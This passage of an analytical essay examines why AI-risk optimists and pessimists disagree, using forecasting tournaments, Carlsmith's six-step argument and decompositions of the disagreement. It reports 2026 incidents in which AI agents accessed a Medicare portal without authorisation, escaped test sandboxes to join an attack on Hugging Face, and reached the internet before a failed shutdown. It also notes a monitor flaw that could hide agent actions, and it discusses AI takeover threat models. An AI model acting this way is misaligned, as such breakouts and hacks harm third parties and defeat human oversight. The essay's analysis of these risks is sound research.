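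### Mass death and extinction

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is terrible, but a global catastrophe would kill about 8,000 times as many. Agreement about the first needn't carry over to the second. The 2022 tournament asked about several levels of harm from engineered pathogens, and Williams reports these medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
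| More than 1% of people die within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| More than 10% die within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.75 |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The disagreement grows with the size of the disaster, but its direction reverses for bioweapon attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. The superforecasters expected 0.19 such attacks by 2050, more than the experts, whose median was zero.

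Dividing the third row by the second gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thinks a global catastrophe would be to end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply about 1%, and the experts' imply 33%. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than four for mass death, but by a factor of about 27 for whether mass death would lead to extinction. Only seven experts answered the final survey on the two worst outcomes, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be only noise.

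Optimists have a good argument that a disease would be unlikely to kill everyone. It spreads through contact, so it doesn't easily reach people on remote islands or in isolated communities, and survivors can learn to avoid it. Many optimists in the 2023 study thought killing everyone was very hard for similar reasons. Williams suggests the experts may have had something else in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. An AI that wanted nobody to survive could keep trying after the first attack, which a terrorist probably couldn't.

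Biology's share of the wider disagreement depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed by 9.87 percentage points on the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Biorisk experts and superforecasters differed by 2.2 points on the probability that engineered pathogens would cause one. If the AI experts shared the biorisk experts' view, and if AI were involved in every such attack, biology would account for about 22% of the AI gap. For extinction, the same calculation gives 0.99 points out of 2.62, or 38%.

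Both shares are probably too high as estimates of how much biological uplift contributes, because some attackers would not need AI. The forecasts for engineered pathogens may also include cases where an AI takes control and then kills people with a pathogen. Those cases belong to the disagreement about alignment, since no trial of how much AI helps a novice could settle them. On the other hand, AI safety researchers may worry more about pathogens than the biorisk experts do, and all of these forecasts were made before AI could outperform virologists on a test.

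## Whether institutions would respond in time

The optimist arguments about epidemics and about alignment both rely on institutions, meaning governments, companies and the organizations that check on them.

Responding to a danger in time takes four abilities, and an institution can have some without the others:

- noticing the danger while there is still time to act
- deciding what to do about it
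- enforcing the decision, even on people or machines that get around it
- holding back from something profitable or powerful while rivals go ahead

If an institution had an independent 80% chance of managing each of these four tasks, it would manage all of them only 41% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a government that sees a danger clearly will usually find it easier to agree on a response. But failing at any one task can be enough to make success at the others useless.

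### Ozone and anthrax

Optimists expect smaller disasters to come before a big one and frighten people into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters in the 2026 expert panel expected such warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The response to ozone depletion is a good precedent for institutions acting in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. The treaty also restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought little advantage. The world has since almost stopped making these gases.

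Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI, since a small number of companies made most of the gases responsible and were already working on substitutes. The treaty still came 13 years after the first warning. That would be fast enough for the optimist in the takeoff example, who expects 25 years between human-level and far superhuman AI, but much too slow for the pessimist, who expects one year.

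Pessimists think competition, secrecy and speed will defeat the response, and they have a precedent too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. That was a warning event, but the government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. (No global catastrophe followed, so institutions can fail badly and the world can still be lucky.)

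Some of the people building AI agree with the pessimists that institutions move slowly compared with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He contrasts this with AI, which in four years went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

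The two camps largely agree on what institutions *should* do. In the joint essay in Asterisk, people from both camps supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Several events in 2026 partly tested whether anyone will do enough of this in time.

### Noticing: the Medicare breach and outside evaluators

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days later.

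The direct harm seems small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened non-public files as well as public ones. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had probably not reached any personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

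Albanese was angrier about the delay, which he said was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). OpenAI may have needed part of that time to find the breach. It began a broad review of its models' activity only after a larger attack in July. The failure was in detection if OpenAI found the breach late, or in disclosure if it knew earlier and waited. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the Australian government was also slow.

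An optimist can point out that the review worked. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and even a minor breach led a prime minister to raise the matter at the United Nations. But Australia apparently learned of the breach only because the company that caused it disclosed it. A pessimist can fairly ask what would have happened if the company had kept quiet or the model had hidden its tracks.

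One remedy is to put outsiders inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get roughly the same access as employees. In October the company gave this access to six people from METR. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them, whereas it could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report that month.

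In a trial at OpenAI, two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several flaws in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

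Evaluators improve an institution's ability to notice problems, and the optimist is right to count them as progress. The pessimist replies that evaluators can't order anyone to stop, and that companies let them in voluntarily. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to admit them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who is much more pessimistic than Amodei, supports the same requirement in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

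### Deciding: the June directive and a forecast

The US government has shown that it can act against a leading developer. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive suspending access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, says the directive took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and that the government then limited access to OpenAI's models too.

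This supports the optimists more than it may seem to. A government that many people expected not to intervene took a valuable product off the market without waiting for a disaster. But the directive came after Anthropic had released the models, and it restricted who could use them, not what Anthropic could build next. The fast takeoff that pessimists fear starts inside a company, with models nobody outside has used. The suspension also lasted only twenty days, which could mean that the government got the safeguards it wanted or that it gave in.

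Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had finished forecasting when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

The directive didn't meet the forecast's criteria because the models had already been released. The institute said it would watch whether government action on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, met them, so the forecast could resolve much earlier than most of the panel expected.

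Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it, and that companies' voluntary restraint makes state action less necessary.

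The panel doesn't seem to think a restriction will require a disaster. The experts give a 75% chance of a restriction by 2034, but their medians imply only a roughly 31% chance that, by 2035, AI will have killed at least 50 people in one event or done $100 billion of damage.

Experts and superforecasters gave the same 50% forecast, so they probably don't disagree about whether governments will ever step in. They could still disagree about how much it would help. One blocked release would be enough for the forecast to come true, and the company could go on using the blocked model for its own research. An optimist may take 50% within four years as a sign that governments are moving, while a pessimist may note that it leaves an even chance of no such restriction by 2030. The panel took seriously the possibility that AI would match the best humans by then.

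### Enforcing: OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of the restricted environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on July 20 and paused some of its training for two weeks. It announced the pause on August 18. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer when asked when the slowdown had begun.

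The pause covered only reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI also improved its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what is used to run the models being watched.

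The new system got its test on September 20, when an agent working on a search task found that it could reach a service that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, half of OpenAI's target time. But the automatic shutdown failed, so OpenAI couldn't enforce its own rule, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

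The company stopped running its most capable models altogether and did not resume training until October 1. During the break, it had teams of agents try to escape from its sandboxes and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

OpenAI also published its account of the September incident within five days. Australia had earlier waited 84 days, so this supports the optimist's view that institutions learn from mistakes. OpenAI also paused twice despite commercial pressure. Liu reports that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that some investors were disappointed with its growth.

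Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements were not enough. Kahn also reports that another research group, Transluce, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI decided when to pause, what the pause covered and when it was safe to resume, and outsiders had little way to check those decisions. Liu quotes people online who wondered whether a safety pause might be a cover for a training run that had gone badly.

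Three days before resuming training, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats rigorous documentation, like that for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal.

Pausing training also didn't keep a worrying model from the public for long. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may have added adequate safeguards by then, but a pessimist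 doesn't have to assume it did.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, so both reasons involved hacking. If defenders had held the advantage in cyberspace, the attack would probably have failed and Astra would have looked less alarming, so OpenAI might not have paused. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a danger that didn't involve hacking.

### Holding back: Anthropic's six weeks

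A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with what the models could do. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly agreed by the night of his request, but the US and Chinese governments had not. The two governments have since taken smaller steps, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

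Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purposes were better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, and no incident prompted the delay. The passage describes six weeks as very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

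Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the 42-day delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use what the researchers learn.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei suggests that a law should set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days to begin with. These are the estimated delays if the wait applied throughout a takeoff:

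| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days |

The first two rows give Lifland's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The last row, for a 60-day wait, comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so the last row doesn't independently confirm the first two. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

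Anthropic's decision is a counterexample to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, since the company gave up time without an accident forcing it to. The estimate in days also omits the delay's main purpose, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If that succeeds, the six weeks were useful even if they hardly changed the timeline.

The pessimist can answer that six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and that giving up those weeks gained the world a few days. Few companies will hold back alone for long if they lose that much of their lead and achieve that little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing to 85.

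### Why this disagreement is hard to isolate

Much of the apparent disagreement between Amodei and Lifland over how much restraint institutions should impose is about alignment. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland's plan probably needs an international agreement, while Amodei's might work with American law alone. Governments that could carry out Amodei's plan might therefore be unable to carry out Lifland's.

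Amodei is more fatalistic about governments than Lifland. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible as well as undesirable, while Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

How fast institutions need to respond depends on takeoff speed. An 84-day reporting delay is trivial if takeoff lasts 25 years, as the optimist expects, but it would use up almost a quarter of the one year the pessimist expects.

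The invented pair from earlier can show how much these two dependencies matter. Supposing that defenders are favored and that developers have built an AI that would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, the pessimist gave a 30% chance that nobody would stop it, and the optimist gave 10%. That looks like a disagreement about institutions. But they could both believe every number in this table:

| Chance that nobody stops the AI | Developers know how to repair it | Nobody knows how to repair it |
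|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 5% | 10% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 40% |

If a repair exists, a government only has to make developers use it. Otherwise, everyone has to stop using and building such AI until somebody finds one, which requires much stricter rules. With a fast takeoff, all of this has to happen in months.

Suppose the optimist sees a 20% chance of a fast takeoff and a 25% chance that nobody knows a repair, while the pessimist puts these at 80% and 75%. If the two are independent, the optimist's overall figure is 0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 40%, or 10%. The pessimist's is 0.05 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 40%, or about 30%. They agree about institutions, so the whole difference comes from their views on takeoff speed and alignment.

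Two people have to be asked about the same scenario to find out whether they disagree about institutions. If the pessimist had put the chance of institutions responding too late to a fast takeoff with no known repair at 60%, and the optimist had put it at 40%, the 20-point gap would reflect a disagreement about institutions.

Even this can go wrong, because institutions can change the speed of takeoff. A law that imposed a long waiting period might turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Someone who included such a law in their estimate of the chance of a slow takeoff shouldn't count it twice by including it again when judging whether institutions would respond in time.

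The evidence from 2026 also covers the table unevenly. OpenAI could repair the faults it found in its sandboxes, and it had weeks to do so. Its pauses are therefore evidence mainly about the top left cell, where both people already expect institutions to cope. They provide very little evidence about the bottom right cell, which accounts for 24 of the pessimist's 30 points.

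## Dividing the remaining gap among the four disagreements

Nobody has measured how much the disagreements about alignment, takeoff speed, biology and institutions each contribute to the remaining gap. Three methods give partial answers: multiplying out a chain of steps, changing the scenario, and comparing the arguments people give. The people whose views make up the data were not asked to hold cyber fixed, so the gap these methods divide still includes some disagreement about cyber.

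### A chain of six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks one route to catastrophe into six steps. Each step is conditional on the earlier ones, and all six would have to happen by 2070.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. This AI also makes plans and understands how power would help it carry them out.
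2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use such AI.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some systems in use do seek power, and cause something like $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
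6. Catastrophe: losing power in this way counts as an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these steps 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, and later raised the overall estimate to about 10%. Twelve reviewers then published their own estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also put the questions to superforecasters, whose medians appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Here are those medians and three of the reviews, one by a pessimist (Eli Lifland) and two by optimists (Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel):

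| Step | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 30% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 30% | 0.52% | 0.41% | 0.21% |
| Overall estimate given | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% |

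Because each total is a product, the ratio between two totals is the product of the ratios at each step. Lifland's total is 58 times Aschenbrenner's, and 2.6 × 1.125 × 1.875 × 1.385 × 4 × 1.9 gives the same 58. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each step has a definite share of the gap:

share of a step = log(pessimist's figure / optimist's figure) ÷ log(pessimist's total / optimist's total)

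| Share of the gap with Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 24% | 18% | −4% |
| Incentives | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 16% | 37% | 5% |
| High-impact failures | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Disempowerment | 34% | 23% | 56% |
| Catastrophe | 16% | 5% | 17% |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reach almost the same low total for different reasons. Garfinkel's largest disagreement with Lifland is about whether alignment is hard, while Aschenbrenner's is about whether people could correct AI that went wrong. How much alignment matters to the disagreement therefore depends on which optimist is compared with Lifland.

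The superforecasters' estimates are the most surprising, because they rate alignment as harder, and the AI in question as more likely to exist by 2070, than Carlsmith does. Nearly all of the gap between them and Lifland comes from the last three steps. A negative share means the optimist gave the higher figure at that step.

A survey in Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* also points to disempowerment. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about similar steps, supposing that AGI had already arrived. The 14 who considered themselves experts put the chance of disempowerment at 76% on average, against 57% for all respondents. Bates concludes that this step drives almost all of the difference between the two groups' results, but on a log scale it accounts for 62%, which is the largest share. The 57% average includes the experts, so the gap between experts and non-experts is larger than these figures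 show.

### Matching the steps to the four disagreements

The six steps don't correspond one-to-one with the four disagreements. Alignment covers one whole step and part of the next, since a system that seeks power after deployment has got past its developers' tests. Institutions affect both the incentives to build dangerous AI and whether anyone stops it. Takeoff speed matters mostly at the disempowerment step. According to Aschenbrenner's review, correction is fairly easy unless AI improves suddenly or many systems sustain a shared deception for a long time.

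The first and last steps belong to none of the four disagreements. The first step, timelines, is about when AI arrives, not how fast it takes off. The last step, catastrophe, is partly a moral question, as Carlsmith notes. Aschenbrenner gave it only 50% because AI that escaped human control might have values not much worse than ours, or even better ones. Together these two steps account for 13% to 39% of the three gaps.

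Carlsmith's argument has no step for biology. It is about AI that seeks power for itself, so it leaves out a person who uses AI to make a pathogen. Biology's absence from the shares above therefore doesn't mean that biological uplift is unimportant.

In the disempowerment step, hacking and pathogens are among the means an AI might use. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says it is harder to tell stories of AI gaining a decisive advantage without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Soares considers these and a few other abilities easily sufficient for such an advantage.

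To hold cyber fixed, each reviewer would have to estimate this step again, assuming one cyber outcome. Aschenbrenner gave cybersecurity as one reason to expect people to regain control. Suppose that a win for attackers would raise Aschenbrenner's 20% to 40% and leave Lifland's 80% unchanged. The gap, expressed as a ratio, would fall from 58 to 29, and this step's share of it would fall from 34% to 21%. Timelines would then have the largest share, at 28%, although nobody's view of timelines had changed.

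The estimates are also old. After the progress of the last few years, few people would still give the timelines step a probability as low as 25% or 30%. If all three reviewers now treated that step as certain, Lifland's total would be 22 times Aschenbrenner's and 34 times Garfinkel's. Disempowerment would account for 45% of the gap with Aschenbrenner, and alignment difficulty for 46% of the gap with Garfinkel.

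The product of the steps is consistent with the overall estimate for Lifland, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel. Daniel Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but the overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, partly because the product of several medians need not be the median of the products. Because of this mismatch, their column divides a 144-fold gap, although the overall estimates differ only 30-fold.

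Group averages can also mislead because the gap between them may not resemble the gap between any two people in those groups. Multiplying all respondents' average answers for each step gives a 19% risk. But when Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and repeated this 5,000 times, about half of the results were below 3%. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another step can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The results would still average about 19%, so this doesn't prove that the risk is low.

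### Changing the scenario

A simpler method is to measure how much a forecast moves when one fact changes. In the 2026 expert panel, the median forecast of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow through 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, a fivefold difference. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' forecast for the same outcome was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Since log 5 is 93% of log 5.6, the speed of AI progress could apparently account for 93% of the gap between those two groups. For the 2023 study, where the pessimists' 20% was 167 times the optimists' 0.12%, the same calculation gives 31%.

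Both figures are estimates rather than measured shares. They combine forecasts that different people made up to four years apart, and the 2023 study used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The panel's scenarios also varied how far AI advances by 2030 rather than takeoff speed.

The calculation also assumes that pessimists are certain of rapid progress and optimists are certain of slow progress. If a pessimist instead gives rapid progress a 60% chance, an optimist gives it 20%, and both accept the panel's estimates of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow, their overall estimates are 6.8% and 3.6%. That is a ratio of 1.9, which lowers the 93% to 37%. Even 37% may be too high for experts and superforecasters, since superforecasters in the same panel now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

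The ratio of five could be inflated if people blame AI for more disasters in a world with more AI. The panel's estimates of catastrophe from any cause provide a rough check. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put this risk at 15% after rapid progress, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. After slow progress, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total to AI, so their 2% for AI implies a total of about 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the risk from AI seems to add to other risks instead of replacing them.

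It is better to have both camps suppose the same scenario and see how much of their disagreement goes away. The follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament did this for the arrival of AGI by 2070 and, separately, for explosive growth by 2070, with the same threshold as in the 2023 study. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of extinction:

| Supposition | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
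|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

On a log scale, the gap for 2100 shrinks by 18% if we assume AGI and by 50% if we assume explosive growth. The experts are less worried about explosive growth than about AGI, perhaps because, like one pessimist in the 2023 study, they take such growth as a sign that people are still in control.

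We may learn more about takeoff from the later deadline. Given AGI by 2070, extending the deadline by a century triples the superforecasters' estimate but raises the experts' by only a sixth. The experts seem to think that if AGI is going to kill everyone, it will do so within a few decades, while the superforecasters expect any such disaster to take longer. This looks like a large disagreement about something close to takeoff speed.

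The evidence is weak, though, because few experts answered and the conditional questions covered extinction from any cause. Extending the time frame by a century therefore also adds other dangers to the estimates.

### Comparing stated arguments

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared arguments instead of probabilities. They took episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and had language models break each guest's views on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

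The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared 9,182 pairs, each containing an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion from different speakers, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They found 19,499 clashes between premises in those pairs. They labeled 12,761 of the clashes as roots, meaning that settling another clash would not resolve them.

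In the average pair, 40% of the roots of disagreement were about what causes what and 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Another 11% were about values and 4% about definitions. So these guests' disagreements rarely came from one of them caring less about extinction.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the causal story they told, and sorted the stories by hand under five questions:

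| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly could decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 | 26% |
| Can developers engineer motivation, alignment and control? | 29 | 35 | 30% |
| Is the risk human misuse, or AI acting on its own? | 12 | 16 | 13% |
| Would advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 | 15% |

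The first two questions roughly match takeoff speed and alignment. Institutions come up under several questions, and biology hardly comes up at all. But these counts measure how often guests made an argument, not how much it affects their estimates. A guest may mention the argument that is easiest to explain, and the host's choice of guests and questions also affects the counts.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models reported the guests' arguments accurately, but the check did not test whether the models correctly identified which premises clashed or which clashes were roots.

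The comparison of Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, shows why that matters. The models found seven clashes between these two computer scientists and called three of them roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AIs could defeat rogue ones and so make a failure recoverable
- whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technologies, applies when there is no second chance

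The other four disagreements were about alignment and control, such as whether developers can build obedience into AI and whether better AI is also safer AI. The models predicted that all four would disappear if the two men agreed about gradual progress. This seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully verify software that modifies itself, which applies equally to software that improves slowly.

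LeCun also argued that language models give little help with biological weapons, which take practical skill to make. Yampolskiy's argument didn't mention biology, so the models had nothing to compare and recorded no clash, which could be mistaken for agreement. Yampolskiy mentioned cybersecurity only to contrast it with extinction, because people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but could not recover from extinction. Settling the cyber balance would not affect that argument.

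### Why the order matters

Alignment accounts for none of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy if they settle takeoff speed first and the models are right about what follows, but it accounts for four of their seven clashes if one counts each clash separately. Alignment's share also depends on the method used when the disagreement is expressed in numbers.

Take the invented pair, suppose that defenders are favored, and let the two agree about institutions, as in the last example about them. They differ about alignment (whether developers will build a dangerous AI, and whether anyone would know how to repair it) and about takeoff speed. Their figures give these chances of catastrophe for each mixture of their beliefs:

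| | Optimist's view of takeoff | Pessimist's view of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's view of alignment | 0.5% | 1.06% |
| Pessimist's view of alignment | 7% | 14.9% |

The optimist starts at 0.5%. If the optimist first adopts the pessimist's view of takeoff, the estimate rises by 0.56 points, which is 4% of the 14.4-point gap. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's view of alignment first and takeoff second, the change on takeoff adds 7.9 points, or 55% of the gap. Takeoff matters much more to someone who expects dangerous AI than to someone who thinks it is unlikely.

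The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to deal with this in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages over every possible order. Let v(S) be the estimate of someone who takes the pessimist's view on the topics in S and the optimist's view on the rest. Then

share of topic i = average, over all orders, of v(topics before i, plus i) − v(topics before i)

Here takeoff gets the average of 0.56 and 7.9 points, which is 4.2 points or 29%, and alignment gets the other 71%. This is the same equal-weight averaging used earlier to remove cyber's part of the gap, applied to only two topics. On a log scale, the order of the two topics doesn't matter because each estimate is a product, and takeoff gets 22% and alignment 78%.

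Averaging treats every order as equally sensible, but if someone thinks alignment is hard *because* takeoff will be fast, it makes more sense to settle takeoff first. The result also depends on how one divides the topics. Counting the two alignment questions separately lowers takeoff's share from 29% to 27%. Four topics can be settled in 24 orders, which involve 16 mixtures of the two people's beliefs, so a real pair would have to say what they would think under many mixtures that neither of them holds. Nobody seems to have asked a real pair to do this.

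### How far the three methods agree

| | Chain of steps | Change of scenario | Podcast arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 5% to 37%, plus part of the failures step | Not measured | About 30% |
| Takeoff speed | Part of disempowerment, which has 23% to 56% | 93% or 31% if each camp is certain of its scenario, and less otherwise | About 26% |
| Biological uplift | No step | Not separated | Hardly mentioned |
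| Institutions | Incentives, and part of the failures and disempowerment steps | Not separated | Spread over several questions |

The percentages in different columns measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. In both the chain and the podcast, alignment matters but doesn't dominate, and much of the disagreement is about what happens after alignment fails: whether failures are recoverable, how fast things go wrong, and who could step in. None of the three methods could detect biology properly, so its small share is not a finding.

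### Distrust of long arguments

Perhaps all four disagreements arise because pessimists trust theoretical arguments with several steps more than optimists do. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups also started from different precedents. The optimists assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the pessimists thought of what happened to other species when more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared.

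Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the kind of argument made for it is reliable, and 0.1% otherwise. The pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance that such arguments are reliable, and the optimist thinks 2%, so their overall estimates are 20% and 0.6%. If someone asked them about alignment, takeoff and institutions in turn, the optimist might give a low answer each time. Any of the methods above would then divide the gap among several topics, even though it comes entirely from their disagreement about whether such arguments are reliable.

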